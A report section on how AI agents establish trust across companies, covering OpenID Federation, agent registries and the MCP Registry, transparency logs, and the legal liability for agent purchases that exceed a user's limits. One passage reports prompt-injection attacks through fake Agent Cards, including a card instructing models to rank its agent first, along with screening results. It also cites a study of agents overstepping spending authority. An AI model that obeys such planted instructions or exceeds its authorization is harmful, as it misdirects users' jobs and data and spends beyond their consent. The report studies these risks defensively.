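This expiry largely replaces revocation. Hedberg and colleagues define no revocation process, because they expect members to refresh their chains often. If all four statements last 24 hours and the federation expels Alder one hour after Cedar fetched them, Cedar could keep accepting Alder's agent for another 23 hours.

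In statement 3, the federation can also limit path length and names, much as a cross-certificate does. With a path length of 1, Alder can register its own agents but can't admit another organization that registers agents of its own. A naming constraint can restrict Alder to addresses ending in `.alder.example`. A chain that breaks either rule is invalid.

The third standard constraint limits *entity types*, the roles a member may play. If the federation allows Alder's systems to act only as clients and one of them also claims to be an identity provider, Cedar removes the extra role and keeps the rest.

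Federations can define other constraints, but recipients must ignore any they do not understand. An airline with older software would therefore ignore a new constraint that set a spending limit. To prevent this, the federation could put the limit in a new claim and mark the claim as critical. Entity statements allow this, unlike ordinary tokens.

### Combining policies along the chain

The federation and Alder can each set a *metadata policy*, which restricts what the agent's statement about itself may contain. Suppose the federation lets its members' clients request the scopes `book` and `read`:

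```json
{
  "metadata_policy": {
    "oauth_client": {
      "scope": { "subset_of": ["book", "read"] }
    }
  }
}
```

Alder's policy has the same form but lists `book` and `cancel`. The agent's own statement asks for all three scopes. Cedar works out the result like this:

1. It looks for nonstandard policy rules that either statement marks as critical. There are none here. If Cedar found one it couldn't process, it would have to reject the chain.
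2. It takes the federation's policy, because the highest authority comes first. The allowed scopes are `book` and `read`.
3. It merges Alder's policy into the first. Two `subset_of` rules merge into the scopes they have in common, which leaves `book`.
4. It applies the merged policy to the agent's statement and removes `read` and `cancel`.

In symbols,

$$\{\text{book, read, cancel}\} \cap \{\text{book, read}\} \cap \{\text{book, cancel}\} = \{\text{book}\}$$

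Attenuation applies to an agent's registration, so a lower policy may only keep or tighten the restrictions above it. Alder therefore cannot give its agent `cancel` by adding it to the list.

The result depends on what the agent publishes:

| Scopes in the agent's statement | After the policy |
|---|---|
| `book`, `read`, `cancel` | `book` |
| `read`, `cancel` | An empty list |
| No scope entry | Still no entry |

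The last row shows a possible gap. If the agent lists no scopes, the policy has nothing to restrict, and Cedar falls back on its own rules. The federation can close the gap by marking the entry as `essential`, which makes any chain without it invalid.

Some rules merge differently. Two `add` rules produce everything on both lists, while two `value` rules, which each set an exact value, must agree or the chain fails. *Problems with mandatory merge strategy for path processing of metadata*, a comment on the specification, objects that merging gives unpredictable results when local federations join national ones. It proposes applying the policies one after another instead, so that a national value would replace a conflicting local one. The final standard kept merging, so a conflict leads to a refusal that somebody has to sort out.

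Results can also differ if an agent has two superiors with different policies, because Cedar might build its chain through either one. Hedberg and colleagues leave it to the federation's designers to make sure every route works as intended.

A metadata policy governs everything the agent may ever request from Cedar. It doesn't contain Dana's 1,200-euro ceiling or distinguish her trip from a colleague's. It also compares scopes only by name, so the federation has to define what `book` permits for the calculation to be meaningful.

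### Trust marks

Cedar might want to deal only with members that are licensed travel agencies, or that have promised to cooperate on security incidents. A *trust mark* is a signed statement that a member meets a particular set of requirements. The trust anchor publishes a list of who may issue each type of mark.

To check Birch's license mark, Cedar first builds a trust chain for the issuer. It then verifies the mark's signature and dates and confirms that the mark was issued to Birch. The body that owns a mark can authorize others to issue it. Hedberg and colleagues compare this arrangement to vehicle inspections, where a government sets the rules and private garages carry out the tests.

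Marks vary widely in strength. A federation may let members sign their own marks, and if a mark's list of issuers is empty, anyone may issue it. A mark without an expiry date can remain valid after the facts behind it have changed, so the standard recommends a way to check online whether it is still active.

### Adoption of OpenID Federation

Version 1.0 became final in February 2026. Version 1.1, which followed in May, separates the general rules from those for OpenID Connect and adds no new functions.

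eduGAIN began a pilot at the end of July 2025. By the end of that year, 12 of its member federations were taking part, and six had registered a trust anchor along with working identity providers and services, Kremers and colleagues report. Developers also tested their software together in Amsterdam in 2026, and some kept using the test federation afterward, according to OpenID Foundation's *Nine countries prove OpenID Federation interoperability*.

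Italy appears to be the largest user of OpenID Federation so far. According to *OpenID Federation in the wild*, a website that collects examples, the country's national digital identity system uses the standard to connect millions of citizens with public and private services. Giuseppe De Marco of Italy's Digital Transformation Department co-wrote the standard and built a tool for browsing the Amsterdam test federation. A government can require the services it regulates to join a federation, but no one has that power over all the employers, travel agencies and airlines that might want to deal with one another.

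### Federations for agents

Several organizations have proposed extending this approach to agents. South lists OpenID Federation and systems built on X.509 certificates as ways for agents to establish trust across domains without a central identity provider. SecureAuth, which sells identity software, suggests treating an agent service as the lowest member of a trust chain. A server that recognizes the chain's anchor could then register the agent automatically. SecureAuth notes that a chain establishes trust in only one direction, so Alder's agent would need a separate chain to check Cedar.

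In 2026 the OpenID Foundation also invited companies to demonstrate secure MCP connections within and between enterprises at an industry conference in Las Vegas. The invitation's questions include which agent is calling and whether its permissions still apply in another organization. A trust chain works well for the first question, because Cedar can use it to get a reliable key for Alder's agent, or for the server that signs Alder's grants, without a prior agreement between the two companies. This would supply much of what end-to-end verification lacks under Reece's requirement R2.

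Slow admission delays Alder only once, because after the federation has vetted it, Alder can issue statements about new agents itself. But nobody outside Alder checks those agents, and the federation doesn't help Alder deal with a small hotel that hasn't joined.

The timing of a login is harder to adapt to agents. In eduGAIN, the university vouches for a researcher who is at her keyboard, but Dana might log in at nine in the morning and leave her agent to book a ticket at midnight. Her login shows that she was at work that morning, and the trust chain shows that the agent belongs to Alder. Neither proves that she wanted the ticket, so Cedar still needs a separate grant of authority, as it does with a certificate.

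An anchor that serves thousands of members saves a lot of work, but someone who stole its signing key could introduce false members to everyone who relied on it. Cedar would also be accepting thousands of employers on the federation's judgment, although it could require trust marks for expensive bookings.

Missing attributes, already a problem for universities, could be a worse one for agents, because Alder has commercial reasons to withhold Dana's price ceiling from an airline. Although a login fails without an email address, a purchase can go through without a ceiling unless the federation requires its members' software to reject grants that lack one.

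## Agent registries and directories

If a small hotel belongs to no federation, Alder's agent needs another way to find the hotel's agent and decide whether to deal with it. To help with this, several projects are building *registries*, which are lists of agents or tools that other software can search.

A registry can do up to four jobs. Suppose Alder's agent is looking for a travel agency and comes across Birch.

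- *Finding*: the registry supplies the address of an agent that books flights.
- *Binding a key to a name*: it shows that a public key belongs to whoever controls `birch.example`.
- *Vetting*: someone has checked that Birch is a real company, and perhaps a reputable one.
- *Stating permissions*: some authority confirms what Birch may do, such as sell airline tickets.

The main designs cover different parts of this:

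| Design | Finding | Key and name | Vetting | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed A2A Agent Card | Only if the caller knows the domain | Key to domain | No | No |
| Agent Name Service | Through separate search services | Key to domain and software version | Optional | No |
| AGNTCY directory and badges | Yes | Key to agent identifier | Left to the badge's issuer | No |
| NANDA | Yes | Key to agent identifier | Left to third parties | No |
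| MCP Registry | Yes | Name to domain or GitHub account | No | No |
| Trust Registry Query Protocol | No | No | Left to whoever runs the registry | Yes |

### Getting a key and knowing whose it is

Reece separates *acquisition*, obtaining a stranger's key, from *binding*, establishing that the key represents a particular real-world organization. Infrastructure can solve acquisition. If Birch publishes its key at a standard address, Alder's software can find it there without any earlier contact between the two companies.

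Binding a key to the right organization is harder. Suppose an impostor registers `birch-travel.example` and publishes a key there, as the real agency does on its own domain. Alder's software can download both keys and verify signatures made with either one. Someone still has to find out which domain belongs to the agency, for example by calling a number from a printed contract, or rely on an organization that has already checked.

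In Reece's view, no lookup system can remove this initial act of trust, but companies can check more carefully when more is at stake. Alder might accept an unknown domain for a fare quote but require proof of the company's identity before paying. It can then store the key for later bookings, though an attacker who secretly replaced the stored key could pose as Birch.

### A signed card at a known address

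Anyone with a web domain can publish an A2A Agent Card there without asking a registrar. Alder's agent would check Birch's card like this:

1. It fetches the card from the standard location on `birch.example`. The encrypted connection confirms that it has reached that domain.
2. It gets the key for checking the card's signature, either from keys Alder already trusts or from a web address that the signature gives.
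3. It converts the card to a standard form, so that differences in formatting don't matter, and verifies the signature.
4. It reads the skills and login requirements and decides whether to send the job.

The signature shows that the holder of the key approved this exact card. That helps most when Alder's agent gets the card from somewhere other than Birch's website, such as a search index. If the card and the key both come from Birch's website, an intruder who can replace one may be able to replace both. Birch can withdraw the card by deleting the file, but the signature on any old copy will still verify for as long as Alder trusts the key.

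Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million web domains for Agent Cards and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000 domains. They may have missed agents that companies run on subdomains, such as `agent.birch.example`. They do not report how many cards were signed.

### How a false card misleads the agent that reads it

Before Alder's agent contacts another agent, its language model reads the descriptions on that agent's card. An attacker can therefore influence which agent it chooses just by writing a description. The attacker may publish a card on a new domain, or break into a legitimate company's website and alter its card. In the second case, Alder's earlier vetting of the company helps the attacker.

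Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten kinds of manipulation. Some cards contain instructions to the model or exaggerated claims that raise the agent in the model's ranking. Others misstate what an agent does, or list skills that look harmless separately but are dangerous together. A card can also give a deceptive address for the service. With a false Birch card, an attacker could have Dana's job sent to their own server, along with any personal details that Alder's agent included.

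Two reviewers judged 27 of the 310 cards suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised an agent named Einstein and included the instruction that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. Requiring a signature would not have prevented this, because the publisher could have signed a card containing that instruction. The reviewers judged only the cards' text and did not test the agents' behavior.

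Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested whether a separate language model could screen cards before an agent used them. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that the reviewers distrusted and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the 282 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 45.7 percent of the harmless ones. Nine models were also tested on 260 invented malicious cards, and each caught between 25.8 and 92.3 percent of them.

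### The Agent Name Service

Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, propose tying each agent to a web domain and a software version. Anyone who controls a domain can register an agent:

1. Birch chooses a name such as `ans://v1.2.0.agent.birch.example` and submits it with at least one address where the agent can be reached.
2. A *registration authority* checks that Birch controls the domain by asking it to publish a certain value there.
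3. Birch receives two certificates. A public certification authority issues one for the domain, and a private one issues the other for the full name, including the version.
4. The registration authority records the event in a public log. Birch then adds entries for the agent to its DNS records, which computers use to look up information about a domain.

Alder's agent can find Birch's through an independent search service or look up the DNS records directly. It then chooses how much to check. At the "Bronze" level, it checks only the certificate for the domain. At "Silver", it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in Birch's signed DNS records, and at "Gold", it also checks proof that the registration is in the log. The levels describe what Alder's agent checked and are not grades that Birch has earned.

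Birch can revoke a registration at any time. If a different organization takes control of the domain, the registration authority must revoke the old registration. The draft's target is for revoked certificates to show as revoked within five minutes.

Birch must register a new version whenever it changes the agent's software. This rule is meant to keep a supplier from passing a security audit and then quietly switching to a different model. However, the log proves only which version Birch declared, and Birch's server could be running something else.

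Courtney and colleagues motivate their design with the example of a company that is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's agent and can't tell the supplier from an impostor with a similar domain. The minimum registration doesn't solve this, because the impostor controls its own domain and can register too. To tell them apart, the company would need evidence that the draft makes optional, such as a certificate that confirms the organization's identity or a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for companies.

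GoDaddy, a large seller of web domains that employs one of the draft standard's authors, runs a live version of it. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, the service accepts agents that use A2A, MCP or an ordinary web interface, and checks GoDaddy's own domains automatically. GoDaddy promises in *Discover Verified* that every listed agent has two certificates and a log entry. The April 2026 version of the draft was due to expire on October 15.

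### Transparency logs as a check on the registrar

A dishonest or hacked registration authority could give an attacker a certificate in Birch's name, and Birch might never find out. A *transparency log* makes this easier to detect. It is a public list that the operator can add to but can't secretly rewrite.

The log's software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the *root*. The operator signs the root. To prove that Birch's registration is among *n* entries, the log supplies the neighboring hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry. The number of hashes is at most

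$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

so a proof for a log of one million entries needs only 20. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

If Alder accepts only logged registrations, an attacker posing as Birch has to leave a public entry that Birch can find. But the log records false registrations too, so Birch or a monitoring service has to watch it, and Alder may send money before anyone notices a false entry. Under the draft, a client that can't reach the log falls back to "Silver" and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block access to the log can therefore avoid the check, unless Alder refuses to pay without it.

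If the same company runs both the registration authority and the log, it could add false entries or show Alder and Birch different versions of the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that their protections fail if the two operators collude. Their main remedy is to publish each root on a separate public ledger with its own timestamps, so that Alder and Birch can check they are seeing the same log. They also suggest having different companies run the log and the registration authority.

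### AGNTCY and NANDA

AGNTCY has separate systems for finding agents and identifying them. Its directory is spread over many servers. Each participant publishes records of its agents' skills, and a shared index lists which servers hold the records for each skill.

For identity, Birch can register its agent through a company login system such as Okta's or issue the identity itself. Alder's agent then checks it in three steps:

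1. It looks up the agent's identifier and gets a file containing the agent's public keys and service addresses.
2. It fetches the agent's *badge*, a verifiable credential that can contain the whole Agent Card, from a server called an identity node.
3. It verifies the issuer's signature on the badge.

Alder and Birch don't need an earlier relationship for this. AGNTCY cautions that a valid badge shows only where the agent's description came from, and that trusting the issuer is a separate decision. If Birch issued its own badge, Alder has learned little more than it would from a signed card. Issuers of verifiable credentials can also publish a list of revoked ones, and Alder's software would have to check it.

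NANDA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab, keeps its central index small. The entry for Birch's agent would mostly point to a separate signed document, called AgentFacts, that lists the agent's current addresses, skills and credentials. Alder's agent would look up the entry, follow the link and verify the signatures on both. Birch could then move its agent without changing the index. Outside organizations could also sign statements about what the agent can do, but Alder would have to decide whose statements to believe, as it does with badges. Revocations are meant to take effect in less than a second.

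### The MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry lists tools, such as Birch's fare search, rather than agents. It launched as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and was still in preview in late November 2026.

Anyone who controls a GitHub account or a web domain can publish an entry in the Model Context Protocol registry. To use the name `example.birch/fare-search`, Birch publishes a public key in its DNS records or in a file on its website, then proves to the registry that it holds the matching private key. Only the owners of a GitHub organization can publish under its name, so an ordinary employee can't overwrite the organization's entries.

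The registry checks who controls the name but not what the tool does. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* leaves security scanning to the services that host the code and to marketplaces that copy the list. Alder's software would normally look for Birch's tool in one of these marketplaces and connect to the address in the entry. Some marketplaces are much stricter. Anthropic, for example, reviews tools when developers submit them to its directory and continues to review them afterward.

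Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* calls for removing illegal content, malware, spam and tools that don't work. It allows tools with security vulnerabilities and advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Maintainers mark a removed entry as deleted but usually leave its data available, so each marketplace has to act on the deleted status.

The MCP Registry grew from 3,510 active entries on April 30, 2026 to 18,966 on July 28, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026). *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) counted 24,135 on August 22. Afsar then tried to start 400 randomly chosen tools of a type that runs on the user's own computer. Of these, 37.5 percent never started, and another 13.3 percent required credentials. Afsar tried each tool only once, so some failures may have been temporary, but the result suggests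 that many entries violate the registry's rule against broken tools.

Other measurements found many abandoned tools. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found that about 15 percent of the entries with a usable GitHub link (2,548 of 17,190) pointed to code that was no longer there. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested tools on the open internet, and 193 of 464 had become unreachable about three days later.

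An attacker may be able to take over an abandoned registry entry. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 304 GitHub account names that attackers could register because the original owners had changed names. Registries that still linked to the old names would then present the attacker's tool as the original developer's.

Entries can also change while their names stay the same. Among 8,900 tools with more than one published version, Kraishan found 370 whose service had moved to a different host. Most had probably just changed hosting companies, but the registry can't distinguish a move from a takeover and doesn't notify people who already use the tool. Kraishan recommends that software store the original host and ask the user before accepting a new one.

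The amount of impersonation in a directory depends heavily on moderation. UpGuard, a security company, reports 3 to 15 lookalikes per brand on MCP.so, an unmoderated directory with more than 16,500 entries. The official registry's name check would stop an impostor from using `example.birch`, but not from registering a similar domain. Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* forbid falsely implying a connection to another company, so maintainers have a reason to remove such an entry once somebody reports it.

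Two other feared problems, duplicate descriptions and hidden instructions, were rare. In Afsar's sample, only 10 of 2,766 tool descriptions were exact duplicates, and no two developers had published nearly identical ones, although this comparison would miss copied code with a rewritten description. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 tools for descriptions with hidden instructions to the model and found none. The search used fixed patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions.

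The registry's own checks have failed too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes a flaw in how the registry confirmed that a publisher owned a packaged program. When the service hosting the program was too busy to answer, the registry skipped the check and accepted the entry. A publisher could therefore list someone else's program under its own name. Version 1.7.9 fixed this.

### Asking what an organization is allowed to do

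The Trust Registry Query Protocol, from the Trust Over IP project, standardizes a question about permissions. Suppose an airline association keeps a registry of agencies that may sell tickets. Cedar would use it like this:

1. Cedar verifies Birch's key by some other method, such as a certificate.
2. It asks the association's registry whether Birch has the authorization "sell tickets" under the association's rules.
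3. The registry answers, and Cedar applies its own policy to the answer.

The protocol covers only the query. The association decides who may register, what evidence they need and when to remove them. Cedar can also ask whether the association recognizes another association, for instance one in a different country.

An OpenID Federation trust mark can provide similar information in a signed statement that Birch itself presents. A live query gives Cedar a more current answer, but its drawbacks are similar to those of calling Alder about each booking. Neither method shows what Dana allowed.

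### Who can exclude whom

| Type of registry | Who can exclude an agent | What one compromise could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Central, with one operator | The operator, for everyone who relies on the registry | Every entry |
| Federated, with operators that accept one another | Each operator, for its own entries; the federation can expel an operator | One operator's entries, or all entries if any operator may vouch for any name |
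| Open, with cards on each company's own domain | Each caller, for itself | The agents on one domain |

Real systems mix these types. The MCP Registry is central but admits almost anyone, so most exclusion happens later, when others choose which tools to allow. According to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025), a company can make its employees' code editors block every tool that isn't in a registry it has chosen. UpGuard counted about 57 tools in GitHub's own registry. If many companies chose a list that short, a small developer could publish in the MCP Registry and still reach few customers.

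A federation of registries limits the damage from a break-in only if its members' software restricts which agents each registry operator can vouch for. Courtney and colleagues foresee several registration authorities, with client software that trusts certificates from all of them. A compromised authority could then vouch for an agent that falsely claims to belong to Birch, even if Birch had registered with a different authority. Name constraints like those in certificate bridges could prevent this by limiting the names each authority can certify.

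Separate registries can also share a weakness. OSV's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) reports that different installations of the MCP Registry software once required the same audience value in GitHub login tokens, so someone who obtained a publisher's token for one registry could reuse it at another. OSV rates the flaw low severity, and version 1.7.6 fixed it.

### Could reputation scores replace vetting?

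Vetting is slow, and an annual audit soon goes out of date. A reputation score could draw on an agent's completed bookings, unpaid bills and disputes. Courtney and colleagues note that such a score can change within seconds, so Alder could use it to spot an agency that passed its audit in January and began cheating customers in June. They propose using scores alongside identity checks and audits.

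Evidence from the MCP Registry partly supports scoring. In Kraishan's study, tools whose entries had changed under the same identifier had about three times the odds of a serious security warning. Checking a tool's history can therefore provide useful information with less work than reviewing its code.

Popularity is much less informative about security. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a tool's stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like, and its number of security warnings. The share of tools with a serious warning was 7.5 percent in the most popular tenth and peaked at 18.6 percent in the second-least popular tenth, but it rose and fell in between. Stars are a crude measure, and transaction records might be more informative.

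Any reputation score is less reliable for newcomers, because an honest new hotel has no record and neither does a cheat who has just dropped a bad name and registered a new domain for a few euros. If 40 percent of tools can disappear from the internet within three days, many won't last long enough to earn a meaningful score. An attacker can also build up a good record with small bookings before stealing the payment for a large one, or break into an agent that already has a good record.

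Attaching the score to a company instead of a domain would make it harder to escape a bad record. Courtney and colleagues suggest using the Legal Entity Identifier for this, so that a score follows the company across all its domains. But someone first has to confirm that the agent belongs to the company with that identifier, which requires some of the vetting the score was meant to replace.

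## Contracts and liability

A directory can help Alder find Birch, but it doesn't settle who pays when a booking goes wrong. Suppose Birch's agent asks Cedar for a nonrefundable seat at 1,350 euros and Cedar's agent sells it. Dana had allowed only a refundable fare of up to 1,200 euros, so she rejects the ticket. Cedar wants its money, and no human at any of the three companies reviewed the purchase beforehand.

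Alder has a service contract with Birch, and Birch has a sales agreement with Cedar. Alder and Cedar have no contract with each other unless Birch's purchase created one. The law varies by country, but US law is a useful guide because it has had rules for contracts between programs since 1999.

### Contracts that no human reviewed

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is likewise not invalid just because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as the law attributes their actions to the person the contract would bind.

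Alder therefore can't escape the purchase merely by pointing out that software made it. But Cedar still has to show whose purchase it was.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) adopted in July 2024, covers that question. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a new text is meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL laws.

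Under Article 7 of the Model Law, a court would attribute the request for the 1,350-euro seat like this:

1. If the parties to the contract had agreed on a procedure for attributing their systems' actions, the court follows it. Birch and Cedar might have agreed, for instance, that every request signed with Birch's key counts as Birch's.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. The official guide lists factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.
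3. The court does not change its answer just because the result was unexpected.

Most of these factors point to Birch, which deployed its agent and controls its settings. However, UNCITRAL treats attribution as a preliminary step and leaves liability to other law. It also leaves agency law in place, because the company using a system may be acting for somebody else.

A related provision, Article 6, prevents a court from rejecting a contract only because its terms are in computer code. Dana's price ceiling could therefore be a contract term even if it existed only as a field in a token. But according to the guide, code often just carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere, so Cedar's receipt of the field wouldn't prove that Cedar agreed to it.

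### Why software is not an agent in law

In law, an *agent* is a person or company that acts for another, the *principal*, with the consent of both. Software can't consent, own money or pay damages. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. UNCITRAL takes the same view, and avoided the word "decision" for a system's output so as not to imply that the system had a will of its own.

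In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterward. The airline refused to give Moffatt the reduction and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, ruling that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply.

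The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned careless information that a company gave its customer. In Dana's case, the buyer's side made the mistake. Still, the same reasoning would stop Birch from blaming its agent for the choice of seat.

### What authority Birch had

The legal agents in Dana's case are companies. Dana was arranging travel for her employer, so Alder is probably the principal and Birch its agent. Under the Restatement, Birch can bind Alder to Cedar in two main ways.

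*Actual authority* covers what Birch reasonably believes Alder wants, based on what Alder has told it. Birch probably had actual authority to buy this ticket if Alder's agent wrote only "book Dana a flight", but had none if the agent passed on Dana's limits.

*Apparent authority* protects Cedar if Cedar reasonably believed that Birch could make the purchase and that belief came from something Alder had said or done. Birch's own assurance is not enough. Alder has never contacted Cedar, but a court might find that by hiring a travel agency, Alder signaled that the agency could buy ordinary tickets.

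In a signed grant, Alder would tell Cedar directly that Birch may buy a ticket and where that permission ends. If the model in Alder's agent had mistakenly written 12,000 euros into the grant, Cedar could reasonably rely on that figure, and Alder would probably have to honor the 1,350-euro purchase.

Long chains can also involve *subagents*. If Birch, with Alder's permission, hires a second agency to book the flight for Alder, the second agency can act for Alder too. Birch remains responsible to Alder for what the second agency does. Cedar isn't a subagent, because it is selling its own seats.

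### Who pays for the ticket

If Birch buys in Alder's name without authority, Cedar can usually claim its loss from Birch, because anyone who makes a contract for another implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. The claim fails if Cedar knew that Birch lacked actual authority.

The likely outcomes are as follows, assuming that no contract provides otherwise and Birch can pay:

| What happened | Does the purchase bind Alder? | Who probably bears the loss |
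|---|---|---|
| Birch bought the seat on its own account | No | Birch |
| Birch booked in Alder's name, and nothing Alder did suggested that it could | No | Birch |
| Birch booked in Alder's name, and Alder's conduct made this look permitted | Yes | Birch, once Alder has paid Cedar and claimed the money back |
| Birch booked in Alder's name, and Cedar knew Dana's limits | No | Cedar |
| Alder's agent never passed on the limits | Yes, if Birch booked in Alder's name | Alder |

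Alder can lose its defense after the purchase. If Dana learns what was bought and takes the flight anyway, Alder may have *ratified* the purchase, which makes it binding as if Birch had been authorized from the start.

### What it means for Cedar to know

Cedar's server might have received Dana's limits in a signed claim that its software ignored. No employee at Cedar knew about them. Article 8, an optional provision of the Model Law, addresses this kind of case. Under it, a party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

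The words "should have known" give Cedar less reason to leave the limits unread. A court could treat Cedar as though it had read the claim if an airline with ordinary software would have done so.

The first condition may be harder for Birch to meet. Agents overstepped so often in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that a company using one would struggle to show that overspending was unexpected. UNCITRAL's test is objective, and information about the system's design and operation may be relevant, so published error rates could weaken Birch's case. The parties may agree to exclude Article 8.

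Singapore's highest court took a different approach to whose knowledge counts when a program trades in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. It argued that the contracts rested on a mistake the seller had known about. The majority looked at what the programmer had known from writing the program until the trades took place, found no knowledge of such a mistake, and upheld the contracts. Under that test, Cedar would be in a weaker position if its engineers had deliberately programmed its agent to discard customers' limits.

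Knowledge can also reach Cedar through Birch. Airlines commonly appoint travel agencies as their sales agents, and the law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows about the job. If Birch knew Dana's limits while selling on Cedar's behalf, Alder could argue that Cedar knew them too. The Restatement makes an exception if the agent owed someone else a duty to keep the information secret. Alder may have imposed that duty on Birch to stop Cedar from raising a cheaper fare to 1,199 euros.

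Telling a company about a limit doesn't always protect the person who set it. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder let a business associate charge up to 500 dollars to his card. He had written to American Express asking it not to let the account exceed 1,000 dollars. The associate charged about 5,300 dollars. An Alabama appeals court held the cardholder responsible because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card. The case is old and from one state, but Dana would be in a similar position if she gave an agent her card details and stated the limit only in an email. A payment mandate would give her better evidence, and a wallet service that checks the mandate could refuse a charge over the limit.

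### The user's permission and the platform's permission

Even if Dana has authorized everything, Cedar may not want her agent on its systems. Such a dispute arose between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon while the customer is logged in. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) demanded that the assistant identify itself, as Amazon's Conditions of Use require, and respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Amazon sued in November 2025 under US and California laws against computer intrusion.

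In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop its AI agent from accessing Amazon. The agent had customers' permission but not Amazon's. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judge found that accessing a website against its operator's wishes may be unlawful even with the user's consent.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court disagreed in August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), three judges lifted the order because the customer, rather than Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person" under the law. It runs in the customer's browser and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability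 for helping Perplexity.

That reasoning may not protect Alder, because its agent would contact other companies from Alder's servers rather than through a browser on Dana's computer. The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to the facts before it. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

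On September 10, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity's assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's shopping assistant, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate the conditions Amazon's customers accepted.

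Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping assistants to online travel agencies, which she said must respect an airline's decision about whether to take part. An airline can write that rule into its agreement with an agency. Cedar would find it harder to impose such a rule on Alder, which has not agreed to any terms with Cedar. Cedar could require Birch to reject requests from unauthorized assistants, if Birch can recognize them.

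### How contracts pass duties down a chain

A *flow-down clause* requires a company to impose on its suppliers the same duty it has accepted. Alder could require Birch to respect Dana's limits and to put the same requirement in Birch's contract with Cedar. Alder and Cedar would have no contract with each other, but if Cedar broke the rule, Alder could claim against Birch, and Birch against Cedar.

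Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, makes such clauses compulsory for some personal data. If Alder hires a company to process data on its behalf, that company needs Alder's written permission before it brings in another processor. The company must impose the same data protection duties on the second processor, and it remains fully liable to Alder if the second processor fails to meet them. Alder also has a right to audits.

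This would help if Birch were handling data only on Alder's instructions and hired a cloud service to run its agent. But it probably doesn't cover the transfer of Dana's passport number to Cedar. European data protection authorities give almost the same example in their guidance and treat the travel agency, the airline and the hotel as separate *controllers*, each responsible for its own use of the data. Cedar therefore has its own duties under the GDPR, but the terms of Alder's contract don't automatically apply to Cedar's use of the number.

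Other industries spread duties in different ways:

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | How breaches come to light | Limits on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic data interchange agreement | Two trading partners, often using a standard form | Missing acknowledgments and conflicting records | Standard forms exclude indirect losses |
| Identity federation agreement | The federation and its members | Complaints and incident reports | In a widely used template, membership alone creates no liability between members |
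| Certificate policy | The body that runs the bridge or certification scheme | Audits and reports of faulty certificates | Depends on the scheme and may exclude most claims |
| Card-network rules | The network | Customer disputes and fraud monitoring | US law limits a cardholder's share of unauthorized charges to $50 |
| GDPR Article 28 contract | EU law and the two companies | Audits, breach notices and regulators | Companies can limit claims between themselves, but not Dana's claims |

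The oldest of these arrangements for automated trade is *electronic data interchange* (EDI), in which companies' computers exchange orders and invoices in a fixed format. Partners first sign an agreement that sets out which messages count as orders and how quickly each side must acknowledge them. The European Commission's 1994 model agreement makes a company responsible for damage caused by an intermediary that it hires to handle its messages or requires its partner to use. The same rule would work well for agents, because it places the loss on the company that chose the intermediary.

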